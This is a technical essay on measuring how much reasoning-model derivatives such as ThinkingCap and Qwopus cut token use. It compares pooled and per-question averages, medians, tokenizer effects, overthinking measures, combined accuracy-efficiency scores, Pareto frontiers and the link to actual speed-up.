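The 52.5% figure is also based on different questions for each model. Each average covers only the questions on which that model finished reasoning, so if Qwopus failed to finish on the hardest ones, its average leaves out the questions that need the most tokens. The page's 35.9% saving on correct answers has the same flaw. A sound figure for reasoning tokens uses the same questions for both models and counts an unclosed chain of thought at its full length.

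Character counts are a poor substitute for token counts, even when both models use the same tokenizer. Jackrong, in *Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash*, reports that a later model wrote 9.9% fewer characters than its base model on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. But the speed table on the same page shows that the later model generated 1.2% more tokens (3,237,457 against 3,198,762). Either it writes text that takes more tokens per character, such as dense notation, or the two counts cover different parts of the output.

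### Three averages

Suppose the base model uses *b* tokens on a question and the derivative uses *d*. The *pooled saving* compares the totals:

pooled saving = 1 − (sum of *d* over all questions) ÷ (sum of *b* over all questions)

The *per-question saving* works out the percentage for each question and averages the percentages:

per-question saving = average over all questions of (*b* − *d*) ÷ *b*

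The *equal-weight mean* takes one saving per benchmark, calculated in either way, and averages those:

equal-weight mean = (sum of the benchmarks' savings) ÷ (number of benchmarks)

BottleCap AI publishes per-question savings for ThinkingCap and each model's mean number of reasoning tokens. Readers can calculate the pooled saving from those means.

| Benchmark | Base model | ThinkingCap | Pooled saving | Per-question saving |
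|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 39,277 | 27,388 | 30.3% | 38.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 15,744 | 10,158 | 35.5% | 41.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10,777 | 3,351 | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3,455 | 1,290 | 62.7% | 53.7% |
| RealWorldQA (questions about photographs) | 2,959 | 913 | 69.1% | 48.5% |
| Claw-Eval (agent tasks) | 919 | 689 | 25.0% | 25.2% |

A few very long responses can produce a gap like the one on RealWorldQA. For example, suppose the base model writes 1,000 tokens on each of nine questions and 20,000 on a tenth, while the derivative writes 600 on each of the nine and 3,700 on the tenth. The total falls by 69%, mostly because of the one long response, but the average reduction per question is only 44%. On HMMT the gap runs the other way, which suggests that ThinkingCap shortened responses least on the hardest problems, where most of the tokens are spent.

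The per-question saving also has an upper limit of 100% but no lower limit. A question that goes from 200 tokens to 800 counts as −300%, which cancels out three questions on which the derivative used no tokens. A few trivial questions that use more tokens can therefore lower the average saving while adding almost nothing to the total token count.

BottleCap AI reports a mean token saving of 45.8% across its twelve out-of-domain benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally. Adding up the twelve mean token counts instead gives 89,560 for the base model and 51,646 for ThinkingCap, a saving of 42.3%. HMMT accounts for 44% of the base model's total, and without it the saving would be 51.8%. BottleCap AI doesn't show how it calculated the 50% in its headline claim, but the plain average of the savings on these twelve benchmarks and the seven in-domain ones is 50.2%.

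Someone who runs the model as a service and pays for every token needs the pooled saving, measured on a sample of the service's own traffic. Someone who types in one question at a time cares more about the per-question saving, preferably its median, which is closest to how much shorter a typical wait will be. The equal-weight mean helps when comparing two derivatives on the same benchmarks, because it keeps one long benchmark from dominating the result, but it depends on which benchmarks the developer chose and doesn't measure the saving either person needs.

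Researchers who measure correct answers per token must also choose between pooling the totals and averaging the ratios for single questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) pools the totals because averaging can give too much weight to short, lucky successes.

### Why a mean needs a median beside it

Most responses are fairly short, but a few run to many times the typical length. This long tail is heaviest among incorrect responses. *When2Think* (2026) found that, with reasoning on, they had a much broader spread of lengths than correct ones. The mean is sensitive to the few very long responses, but they barely change the median, the length that half of the responses exceed. A high percentile, such as the 95th, shows how long the responses in the tail are.

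The results for Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash show why a single number isn't enough to measure savings. Mean length, in characters, fell by 17.7% in mathematics, 8.8% in physics and 5.8% in chemistry. The 95th percentile fell by 13% to 40%, depending on the subject, but the median rose in all three. The model shortened very long responses and made ordinary ones slightly longer. That could be a good trade-off for an agent, where one very long step delays the whole task, but a user with ordinary questions would see no saving.

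Publishing the token count for every question lets readers calculate any average they want. *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2-MTP* does this for a faster-running version of Qwopus on 30 prompts. The pooled saving in output tokens is 27.7%, the mean per-question saving about 27.6% and the median about 26%, so the choice of average hardly matters here. Savings on individual prompts vary far more, and four of the 30 responses got longer. A request for strict JSON went from 1,350 tokens to 225, a saving of 83%, while a programming task went from 5,210 to 7,917, an increase of 52%.

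From the same 30 prompts, a developer could truthfully advertise savings of "up to 83%". BottleCap AI's claim of "over 90% less in best cases" is also a best-case figure. Such a figure depends on how many questions the developer tried, because each one is another chance of an extreme result. It also depends on the base model's longest responses. If the base model loops to 32,768 tokens on a question that normally takes 3,000, a second run of the same model at the normal length would appear to save 91%. BottleCap AI averages five runs per question before comparing, which reduces the effect of such outliers but doesn't eliminate it. Its largest average saving on any benchmark is 74.1%, on GSM8K.

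### How easy questions raise the headline

On the seven in-domain benchmarks, ThinkingCap's equal-weight mean saving is 57.7%, about 12 points higher than on the out-of-domain ones. The in-domain benchmarks are mostly easy for the base model, which scores 94.4% on average, and ThinkingCap was trained on other questions from the same datasets. Because these benchmarks are both easier and more familiar, the table can't show how much of the extra saving comes from each difference. On two sets of harmful requests, where the model mostly has to decide to refuse, the saving is only 21.9%.

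The mix of questions can affect the headline token saving as much as the training does. The table below combines BottleCap AI's figures for GSM8K, where mean length fell from 3,175 tokens to 648, with those for HMMT.

| Share of HMMT questions in the test | Pooled saving | Per-question saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 34% | 56% |

The model is the same in every row. Having one hard question in ten lowers the pooled saving by 23 points, because an HMMT problem uses about twelve times as many of the base model's tokens as a GSM8K problem. The per-question saving falls much more slowly because it weights every question equally. A developer who tests mainly on school mathematics will therefore report a high saving by either method, but an operator whose customers ask hard questions will save less.

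Difficulty alone doesn't predict the saving. ThinkingCap's largest out-of-domain saving is on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science benchmark. How much of the base model's reasoning a question needs may be a better guide. Reporting the saving by difficulty level, or by the length of the base model's response, is more informative than reporting a single average. But sorting by length can exaggerate the saving on the longest responses, because some are long only by chance, and another run on the same question would tend to be shorter even without training. A tester can avoid this by using one run of the base model to sort the questions and another to measure the saving.

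Kaiser and colleagues divide the number of tokens by the amount of work a question contains. Their main test, CogniLoad, consists of generated puzzles about the changing states of several people, so the number of conditions and updates to follow is known exactly. Across 25 models, the average ranged from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit of work. They also check whether models use more tokens per unit on harder puzzles. For benchmarks where the amount of work isn't known, they use the length of a correct response from the most token-efficient model that solved the question, so the measure depends on which models are compared.

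### Counting tokens across different models

A base model and the version tuned from it normally share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so their token counts can be compared directly, but counts from unrelated models may not be comparable. Anthropic warned when it introduced Claude Opus 4.7 that the new tokenizer could turn the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. *Switchcraft* found that identical prompts produced about twice as many input tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for OpenAI's GPT models, and nearly the same number for Kimi-K2.5 as for the GPT models. One model may therefore appear to reason at greater length than another partly because its tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces.

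Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* calls the tokens of a model's own tokenizer *native tokens*. Providers set prices per native token, so these are the right unit for costs. To compare how much two models write, it is better to count both texts with the same tokenizer, but that requires having the text.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company has the full reasoning text. Anthropic's interface returns either a summary written by a different model or nothing, and Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way, so counting the visible tokens gives far too low a figure. OpenAI's interface reports the total number of tokens in a response and how many of them were reasoning tokens, which was 2,624 in an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). Users have to trust these numbers. *Token Inflation* (2026)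 tested three methods for auditing them and found that a dishonest provider could inflate its counts and still pass.

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025), an early attempt to compare open and closed models, used total billed output tokens as a proxy for reasoning. To find out which models showed their real reasoning, it compared the number of visible characters with the number of billed tokens. Open models showed 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for text. Google's Gemini models showed about 1, and OpenAI's models and most Claude models about 0.3, which suggests that users saw only a summary.

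Some of the reasoning token counts that providers reported were unusable. Claude's were the length of the summary, and a few from other models were larger than the count for the whole response. Where a count failed a consistency check and the reasoning text was missing, the researchers estimated the reasoning tokens by subtracting the answer's tokens, estimated at 3.1 characters each, from the total. They then divided each model's tokens on a prompt by those of the most token-efficient closed models on the same prompt, so that long problems would not dominate the average.

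They concluded that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on trivial questions such as the capital of Australia. The test had only 19 prompts, each run five times, and the models are now more than a year old, so the ratios are mainly of historical interest. The method is less dated, and Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* also relies on the counts that providers report, including hidden reasoning. It counts tokens in the returned text only when a provider reports nothing.

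Kaiser and colleagues' 2026 study is the closest successor. It tested 25 open and closed models on about 1,400 to 14,000 puzzles each. For each question, it needs to know only whether the answer was right, how many tokens the model generated, and whether the model hit its token limit. The token count is still the weak point for closed models, because the paper defines it as reasoning plus answer but notes that it can miss hidden reasoning tokens.

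Testers should specify the reasoning settings in each request. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that leaving them out has different effects on different models, even models from the same provider.

### Measures that look inside the chain of thought

Total length doesn't show which part of the reasoning a tuned model has cut. Several measures try to show this, usually by finding where the model reached the answer and treating everything after that as unnecessary.

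EvalScope's *Evaluating the Thinking Efficiency of Models*, a guide to a testing toolkit, splits the chain of thought into steps and uses a second model to find the first step that contains the correct answer. The tokens up to there are the *first correct tokens*, and the rest are *reflection tokens*. To compute its score, the toolkit divides the first correct tokens by all reasoning tokens and averages the result over the questions, counting wrong answers as zero. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% on the easiest level and 54% on the hardest, so a larger share of its reasoning on easy problems came after it had found the answer.

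The score has several weaknesses. The judging model can pick the wrong step, and according to the guide, its errors directly affect the result. Because wrong answers count as zero, a drop in accuracy looks like a drop in efficiency. A model can also raise its score by taking longer to reach the answer, as long as it stops soon afterwards. The definition works only for questions with one recognisable answer, which is why most published figures come from mathematics.

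*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) had the model give a trial answer at each step and found the earliest step at which this matched the model's own final answer, so the measurement didn't require a known correct answer. Across five models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. *DyCon* (2026) used a judging model instead and found that the correct answer typically appeared in the first third to first half of the steps, though the position varied widely between questions.

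The later tokens can still be useful, since the model has no way to identify unnecessary checks in advance. The answer may also change again. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) followed reasoning step by step and found that a fair number of attempts went from correct to wrong as the model continued. For those attempts, the "first correct" position marks an answer the model later abandoned.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts one fixed chain of thought after each step, has the model answer several times from each cut, and records the share of correct answers. The reference point is the earliest cut that reaches the highest accuracy, and everything after it counts as overthinking. This avoids treating a lucky guess in the middle of the reasoning as an answer found, but it needs many extra runs. Picking the best of many noisy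 measurements also makes the reference point look more accurate than it is, so with few answers per cut the method will tend to overstate how many tokens are wasted.

Some measures score individual tokens. Zeng and colleagues compare the probability the model gave each token with the average for that response, on the theory that high-probability tokens carry the reasoning and low-probability ones are mostly filler. In one chain of thought they examined, the word "Wait" scored above average twice near the start, where it introduced useful corrections. It scored far below average twice later on, and the last time it reopened a step the model had already confirmed, using about 700 tokens. This is one example, and a low probability can just as well mean that the model has reached the hard part of the problem.

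To compare a derivative with its base model, it helps to count the tokens each generates before and after it settles on its final answer. If only the second count has fallen, the derivative has learned to stop sooner. If the first has fallen, the derivative reaches its answers with less reasoning, and losing that reasoning is more likely to reduce accuracy on hard questions. ThinkingCap's 67.8% saving on GPQA-Diamond is larger than the 41% to 52% of tokens that the five models in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* generated after settling. If its base model behaves like those five, ThinkingCap must also have shortened some of the reasoning that led to the answer.

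## Scores that combine accuracy and token use

When tuning halves a model's token use but lowers its accuracy by two points, developers and buyers have no obvious way to rank it against other versions or models. *From Long to Short* (2025) gives this conflict between accuracy and length as its reason for adding a third measure that combines them.

Any score that combines accuracy and token use sets how much lost accuracy a given cut in tokens makes up for. Few published scores make this trade-off explicit, and it differs widely between them. For a model with 77% accuracy that uses about 8,700 tokens per question, halving the tokens makes up for a loss of 39 percentage points under one score and 2.5 under another.

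### Accuracy per thousand tokens

The simplest score divides accuracy by length. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, call it Intelligence per Token:

Intelligence per Token = accuracy in percent ÷ average response length in thousands of tokens

*OckBench* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of "per-token intelligence", first ranked models by tokens per point of accuracy, the inverse of accuracy per token. With either ratio, a model that halves both its tokens and its accuracy keeps the same score.

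Dividing accuracy by tokens can favor a much less accurate mode. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 77.1% with 8,728 tokens per question when it reasoned, and 53.0% with 1,943 when it did not. That is 8.8 points per thousand tokens with reasoning and 27.3 without, so the ratio is three times as high for the mode that scored 24 points lower. The number of extra tokens per additional correct answer is more useful. Reasoning added 6,785 tokens per question and raised accuracy by 24.1 points, which is about 28,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. At $3.60 per million tokens, the cloud price that *The Reasoning Tax* lists for Qwen3.6-27B, that is about ten cents. Whether a correct answer is worth ten cents depends on the user, and the ratio doesn't account for that.

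The first OckBench ranking had the same problem. GPT-4o came first on the mathematics questions with 35% correct, ahead of GPT-5 with 73%, because GPT-4o used 495 tokens per question and GPT-5 used 2,336.

The clearest warning about derivatives comes from Bian and colleagues' training runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a short correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and an intermediate reward for a correct answer much longer than the shortest solution found so far. They then varied that intermediate reward.

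| Reward for a correct but long answer | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Intelligence per Token, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 43.6% | 61.4 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 70.4% | 43.1 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 82.2% | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 84.8% | 14.7 |
| Base model | 27.9% | 81.0% | 7.2 |

The model with the best score answers less than half of MATH-500 correctly, while its base model answered 81% correctly. Bian and colleagues made 0.5 their default, so they evidently didn't choose by the score alone.

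Averaging the ratio over benchmarks adds another distortion, because easy benchmarks have short responses and therefore large ratios. The version trained from Qwen3-8B averages 51.0, with MATH-500 contributing almost half of the total and AIME 2024 less than 6%. *From Long to Short* uses the same ratio on a different scale and reports 5.18 for Phi-4-Reasoning on one dataset and 0.50 on another, where its responses average 13,732 tokens, so ratios from different benchmarks can't be compared.

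Ratios are also used to advertise models. Jackrong's second version of the Claude-distilled Qwen3.5-27B was advertised as giving "+31.6% more correct solutions per token". Its chain of thought was 24% shorter than before, and 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.316, so the claim only restates the token saving, with accuracy held constant, and is not separate evidence that the model reasons better. On MMLU-Pro, the model's result fell by 7.2%. If its reasoning there was also 24% shorter, and the 7.2% is a relative fall, correct answers per token still rose by about 22% (0.928 ÷ 0.76) despite the clear loss of accuracy.

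The ratio of accuracy to tokens suits someone who generates programs, tests them and throws the failures away, because they care how many working programs they get from a fixed number of tokens. It is the wrong measure for anyone who can't filter out the wrong answers.

### Counting only the gain from reasoning

*The Reasoning Tax* counts only the accuracy that reasoning adds. Its Token Economy Score compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't, preferably the same model with reasoning switched off:

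Token Economy Score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

Zeng and colleagues' Qwen model gains 24.1 points of accuracy but uses 4.5 times as many tokens as the baseline. Dividing the gain by the token multiple gives a score of 5.4. The paper treats a score of 1 as break-even, but calls this a convention that users can change if accuracy is worth more or less to them.

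The paper reports the score on seven benchmarks. AIME 2025 had the highest average, and LiveCodeBench and IFBench (instruction following) also scored above 1. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond scored poorly, although their questions are hard. The paper's explanation is that both depend largely on recalling facts, and thinking longer won't produce a fact the model hasn't learned.

The same formula can score a single increase in reasoning effort. Moving GPT-5.2 from medium to xhigh raised its accuracy by 2.3 points on AIME 2025 and 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro. The increase scored 1.02 on AIME and 0.26 on MMLU-Pro. The scores differ more than the gains because xhigh used almost six times as many tokens as medium on MMLU-Pro, but only a little over twice as many on AIME.

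The formula gives misleading results if a tester uses it to compare a derivative directly with its base model. The derivative uses fewer tokens, so the divisor is below 1. A one-point loss scores −2 with half the tokens and −4 with a quarter of the tokens, so the larger saving looks worse. Scoring both models against the same run without reasoning avoids this, but the score still tolerates large accuracy losses. A derivative that used half the Qwen model's tokens could have 65% accuracy instead of 77% and still match its score of 5.4, because its accuracy gain over the run without reasoning would also be half as large.

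The score also depends on the baseline behaving normally. The paper dropped one pair from its averages because a Grok model generated 870,000 tokens without reasoning and 48,000 with it. A model whose accuracy rises from 1% to 6% can also score well and still be useless, so the score should be reported with the accuracies. Together they are a reasonable guide to which kinds of question are worth using reasoning on.

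### Scores that blend the two

Du and colleagues later replaced their ratio with a subtraction:

OckScore = accuracy in percent − 10 × ln(1 + average tokens ÷ 10,000)

OckScore subtracts a logarithmic penalty for token use from accuracy, so the penalty grows slowly. Doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.9 points, doubling it from 20,000 to 40,000 lowers it by 5.1, and no doubling lowers it by more than 6.9. A model can't get a high score just by being brief. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 answers 26.0% of the 200 questions correctly with 260 tokens, and at medium effort it answers 86.0% correctly with 4,692. Dividing accuracy by token use favors the first setting, with 100 points per thousand tokens against 18, but OckScore favors the second, with 82.2 against 25.7.

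The multiplier of 10 is a compromise between two estimates. Du and colleagues got about 20 by fitting the formula to the best models in their leaderboard, and 2 to 6 by looking for the value that most often placed newer and larger models above older and smaller ones of the same family. The second method builds the expected ranking into the score, so the leaderboard isn't independent evidence that larger models use tokens better. With a multiplier of 20, the ranking agrees only moderately with the published one (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order).

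Two of the base models used as examples here appear on the leaderboard. Qwen3.6-27B, from which BottleCap AI made ThinkingCap, got 52.0% with 55,329 tokens, for an OckScore of 33.2. A derivative that used half as many tokens on these questions could lose 5.5 points of accuracy and still get the same score. Qwen3.5-9B, from which Horiuchi made Qwick, got 21.5% with 116,222 tokens. Its OckScore is −3.9, lower than a model would get by returning an empty answer to every question.

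Du and colleagues deliberately exaggerated such gaps by keeping the questions on which models differed most in response length, so a saving measured on their benchmark will probably be larger than on ordinary questions. Their token averages also leave out runs that ended in an error, although those runs count as wrong. If the longest requests failed, this may be why GPT-5.4 appears to use fewer tokens on mathematics at high effort (659) than at medium (3,235).

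Du and colleagues also used the score on models tuned to reason less, but their arithmetic is inconsistent. They list a score of 16.3 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had 22.0% accuracy and used 27,238 tokens. The formula gives 8.9, while a base-10 logarithm gives 16.3. They then averaged the model's weights with those of a non-reasoning sibling, which cut the tokens to 12,092 and accuracy to 20.0%. The merged model scores higher with either logarithm, even though its accuracy is two points lower.

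The Overthinking Score comes from Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, who tested 53 models on 14 kinds of simple arithmetic task, such as sorting and adding lists of numbers. They first turn length into an efficiency between 0 and 1, then take the harmonic mean with accuracy (as a fraction), which stays low if either part is low:

efficiency = 1 − (tokens − fewest) ÷ (most − fewest)

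Overthinking Score = 2 × accuracy × efficiency ÷ (accuracy + efficiency)

"Fewest" and "most" are the lowest and highest average token counts among the models tested, so adding a model to the test can change the other models' scores. If the test includes only a base model and a version of it that uses fewer tokens, the base model's efficiency is 0, so its score is 0 however accurate it is.

Even with 53 models, the Overthinking Score can give odd results. Phi-3-mini, which got 35.8% right with 89 tokens, scores 0.566, while Phi-4-reasoning, which got 72.2% right with 6,066, scores 0.352. The study's more useful result comes from comparing accuracy and token counts directly. Plain Phi-4 got 78.9% right with 379 tokens, so on simple arithmetic it was more accurate than Phi-4-reasoning and used far fewer tokens. The Overthinking Score is best used only on its own leaderboard, where the set of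 models is fixed.

Of all these scores, only the one from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReason-Bench*, compares a method directly with the model it started from. Their E³-Score uses two ratios. With *A* for accuracy as a fraction, *T* for tokens, and *A*₀ and *T*₀ for the base model's values:

accuracy ratio = [*A* ÷ (1 − *A*)] ÷ [*A*₀ ÷ (1 − *A*₀)]

token ratio = *T*₀ ÷ *T*

E³ = 1 ÷ [*A*₀ ÷ accuracy ratio + (1 − *A*₀) ÷ token ratio]

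The base model has an E³-Score of exactly 1. The score's accuracy ratio compares odds, the number of right answers per wrong one, so a percentage point gained near 100% counts for more than one gained near 50%. On GSM8K, a method that restricts each reasoning step to a few words cut Qwen2.5-7B's token use from 293 to 46 and its accuracy from 90.6% to 64.8%. Accuracy per token rose more than fourfold, but the method's E³-Score is 0.21.

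The score weights accuracy by the base model's accuracy, so token savings barely affect it when the base model is strong. A method called TokenSkip cut Llama-70B's tokens on GSM8K by 28% and left its accuracy at 95.68%. This result scores 1.01, and even cutting the tokens to zero would not have raised it above 1.05. With Qwen2.5-32B, the same method raised accuracy by one point, cut tokens by 19% and scored 1.23. When the base model's accuracy is near 100%, the score mostly reflects small changes in accuracy, which may be due to chance. The score works better on benchmarks where the base model gets perhaps half to three quarters of the questions right.

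The table below applies all five scores to Zeng and colleagues' Qwen model. The last column shows how far accuracy can fall from 77.1% before the loss outweighs the benefit of halving the tokens.

| Score | Reasoning off (53.0%, 1,943 tokens) | Reasoning on (77.1%, 8,728 tokens) | Loss that halving the tokens makes up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per thousand tokens | 27.3 | 8.8 | 38.6 points |
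| Token Economy Score | baseline | 5.4 | 12.1 points |
| OckScore | 51.2 | 70.8 | 2.7 points |
| E³-Score, with reasoning on as the base | 0.43 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| Overthinking Score, with only these two runs | 0.69 | 0 | depends on the other models |

### The area under an accuracy curve

Those scores are all computed from averages, but *Correct, Concise and Complete*, by Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, uses one that requires the length of every response. A model's overthinking-adjusted accuracy at *t* is the share of questions it answers correctly in fewer than *t* tokens. The score is the area under the curve of this accuracy as *t* rises from 0 to a maximum, divided by that maximum. The paper sets the maximum to the base model's average response length on the benchmark.

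A correct answer scores higher the shorter it is. If the maximum is 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.75, one of 3,000 scores 0.25, and one of 5,000 scores 0, as does any wrong answer. Each question is scored before the results are averaged, so the final score can distinguish a model that answers briefly from one that only gives up early on questions it would have got wrong anyway. A score calculated from average accuracy and average token count cannot do this.

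Setting the cut-off at the base model's average length is a serious weakness when testing models derived from it. The base model gets no credit for correct answers longer than that, so a derived model could get all of those questions wrong and still match the base model's score on them. These questions need long reasoning, and a shortened model is most likely to fail on them. Raising the maximum length fixes this but moves the score closer to plain accuracy.

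The published values also don't fit the definition, under which the area can never exceed accuracy. Rakotonirina and colleagues report areas for Qwen3-8B of 94.3 on LiveCodeBench, where its accuracy is 73.1%, and 75.8 on AIME 2025, where its accuracy is 68.5%. They must have computed the areas some other way, so their numbers shouldn't be compared with anyone else's.

The paper reports a case where the score and the raw results disagree. Its derivative of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was slightly more accurate than the base model (50.7% against 50.3%) and used 26% fewer tokens, but the derivative's area was smaller (59.7 against 62.1). The definition allows this if a derivative shortens very long answers, which earn nothing at either length, and slightly lengthens short ones. The lower score might even be fair for a user with ordinary questions.

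### Splitting the ratio into its causes

Kaiser and colleagues keep the ratio but take it apart. Their starting point is the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens, with tokens pooled over all questions. A correct answer requires the model to finish before the token cap and then to be right, so the ratio splits exactly into three parts:

correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × completion rate × correctness given completion ÷ average tokens

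The completion rate is the share of responses that end before the cap. Correctness given completion is the share of those responses that are correct. A tester can calculate all three parts from the data an ordinary evaluation records.

Three invented models show what the split adds.

| Model | Completion rate | Correctness given completion | Average tokens | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
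| A | 100% | 60% | 3,000 | 0.2 |
| B | 62.5% | 96% | 3,000 | 0.2 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 4,500 | 0.2 |

The ratio is the same for all three models, but their problems differ. Model A is what Kaiser and colleagues call logic-limited. It reasons badly, and making it briefer won't help, so they suggest better reasoning data or answer checking. Model B is context-limited. It reasons well but often runs out of tokens, perhaps because it loops, so they suggest loop detection. Model C is verbosity-limited. It is accurate but wordy, which makes its output the most worth shortening, so they suggest length control.

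Taking the logarithm of efficiency turns a product into a sum. For two models tested on the same questions, the difference in log efficiency equals the difference in log completion rate, plus the difference in log accuracy among completed answers, minus the difference in log average tokens. Each term is the contribution of that factor to the gap.

Where a question's amount of work is known, they split average tokens further:

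average tokens = average work per question × average tokens per unit of work × κ

κ (kappa) is above 1 if the model uses more tokens per unit on the larger questions and below 1 if it uses fewer. A higher κ in a tuned model than in its base model would suggest that training had mostly shortened the reasoning on small questions and left it unchanged on large ones.

On the CogniLoad puzzles, the 25 models ranked noticeably differently by accuracy than by efficiency (rank correlation 0.63). GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 (92% against 89%) but less efficient because it generated more tokens. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 76% and 75%, but Gemini used 2.3 times as many tokens.

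The split shows why models fall behind. Many of the less efficient models were logic-limited, meaning they finished and were not especially wordy but were wrong more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often didn't finish. These findings hold only for the cap that Kaiser and colleagues used, 32,768 tokens for question and response together. They say that models able to handle more tokens might look different with a higher cap. The length of the puzzle mattered more than the difficulty of its steps. Going from 20 steps to 250 cut efficiency by roughly 70% to 90% for most models.

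They then ran 14 open models on three more benchmarks, GSM8K, ProofWriter (logical proofs) and ZebraLogic (constraint puzzles), to see whether a model's ranking on one benchmark predicted its ranking on another. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.64 for efficiency, 0.73 for tokens per unit of work and only 0.34 for accuracy. A model's wordiness therefore seems fairly stable across benchmarks, more so than its accuracy, though 14 models leave wide uncertainty and GSM8K and ZebraLogic were an exception. The κ values on CogniLoad correlated negatively with those on all three other benchmarks, so a finding that a derivative spares the hard questions on one benchmark may not hold on another.

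ThinkingCap's one-point accuracy gain on its in-domain benchmarks came from finishing more responses, as truncation fell to almost nothing. Dividing accuracy by completion rate gives correctness on finished responses, which was about 95.9% for the base model and 95.4% for ThinkingCap. On the responses it finished, ThinkingCap was, if anything, slightly less accurate.

That last comparison is slightly biased against ThinkingCap, and the method can bias other comparisons in the same way. The responses that the base model failed to finish were probably on harder questions, and its correctness figure leaves them out. ThinkingCap finished nearly all of those questions, so its mistakes on them count. Comparing correctness only on questions that both models finished removes the problem. The three parts also overlap, because a response that loops up to the cap both lowers the completion rate and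 raises the average length. The split is still the best of these measures for finding out what training changed, and it takes no extra work to report.

### The trade-off curve

Instead of computing a score, one can plot each model's accuracy against its average token use. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate, uses no more tokens, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The models that no other model dominates form the trade-off curve, or *Pareto frontier*. Dominated models can be ruled out immediately, so one has to decide how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth only when choosing among the models on the curve.

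Rakotonirina and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B are a good example because they trained or reproduced nine versions that think less and averaged each version's results over the same seven benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens | Points per 1,000 tokens | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.9% | 8,298 | 8.4 | no |
| Training attempts cut off at 16,000 tokens | 69.8% | 7,633 | 9.1 | no |
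| Trained on its own shortest correct answers | 69.7% | 7,536 | 9.2 | no |
| Higher reward for the shorter of two correct answers | 68.8% | 6,841 | 10.1 | yes |
| Penalty on tokens after the first correct answer | 69.0% | 6,349 | 10.9 | no |
| Training attempts cut off at 8,000 tokens | 68.6% | 6,337 | 10.8 | yes |
| Penalty that grows beyond 8,000 tokens | 67.6% | 5,954 | 11.4 | yes |
| Penalty after the first correct answer, summary removed | 68.7% | 5,925 | 11.6 | no |
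| Cut-off lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 | 66.9% | 5,434 | 12.3 | no |
| Penalty relative to other attempts at the same problem | 64.8% | 4,583 | 14.1 | no |

No derivative dominates the base model, since each lost some accuracy while saving tokens. Ranking the versions by accuracy per thousand tokens orders them almost exactly by response length and puts the least accurate one first. The curve rules out three versions, and the user has to choose among the rest.

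The slope between two points on the curve gives the price of an extra correct answer. The version with the summary removed uses 1,342 more tokens per question than the shortest version and scores 3.9 points higher. That is about 34,000 tokens for each extra correct answer, or 12 cents at $3.60 per million tokens. Moving from there to the base model takes about 198,000 tokens, or 71 cents, for each extra correct answer. Someone for whom a correct answer is worth 30 cents should take the version with the summary removed. Someone for whom it is worth several dollars should keep the base model or a version within a tenth or two of a point of it, since differences that small aren't reliable on this test.

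A version can also be a poor choice without being dominated, because a mix of two other versions may do better. If an operator sends each question at random to one of two models, the average accuracy and token use lie on the straight line between the two models' results. Sending 63% of questions to the version with the summary removed and the rest to the shortest version would give 67.3% accuracy with 5,434 tokens. The version whose cut-off fell from 8,000 to 4,000 uses the same number of tokens but gets 66.9%.

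Strict dominance can depend on a tiny difference in accuracy. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a derivative of Qwen-4B used a third of its base model's tokens but scored 62.3% against 62.4%, so it doesn't dominate the base model. Two derivatives of Qwen-8B scored 62.7% with 1,476 tokens and 68.3% with 2,313, and both dominate their base model, which scored 61.9% with 6,252. But the tests had a cap of 8,192 tokens. With a higher cap, the 8B base model could use more tokens and score high enough that its derivatives no longer dominate it. Each curve applies only to the questions and cap used to produce it.

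Most releases offer only two data points, the base model and the derivative, although running the base model at its lower effort settings would add more. Two are enough to calculate the number of tokens saved for each correct answer lost. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, CoT-Valve saved 553 tokens per question on GSM8K and lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, or about 61,000 tokens saved per lost answer. On MATH500 it saved 511 tokens per question and lost 3.0 percentage points, or about 17,000 tokens per lost answer. The savings per question were almost the same, but on MATH500, the harder benchmark, CoT-Valve saved less than a third as many tokens for each correct answer lost.

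## Turning fewer tokens into a measured speed-up

All of these scores and curves measure cost in tokens. A person waiting for an answer pays in seconds, and the same cut in tokens can shorten the wait by very different amounts. To a first approximation,

time to finished answer = wait in the queue + time to read the prompt + output tokens ÷ decoding speed

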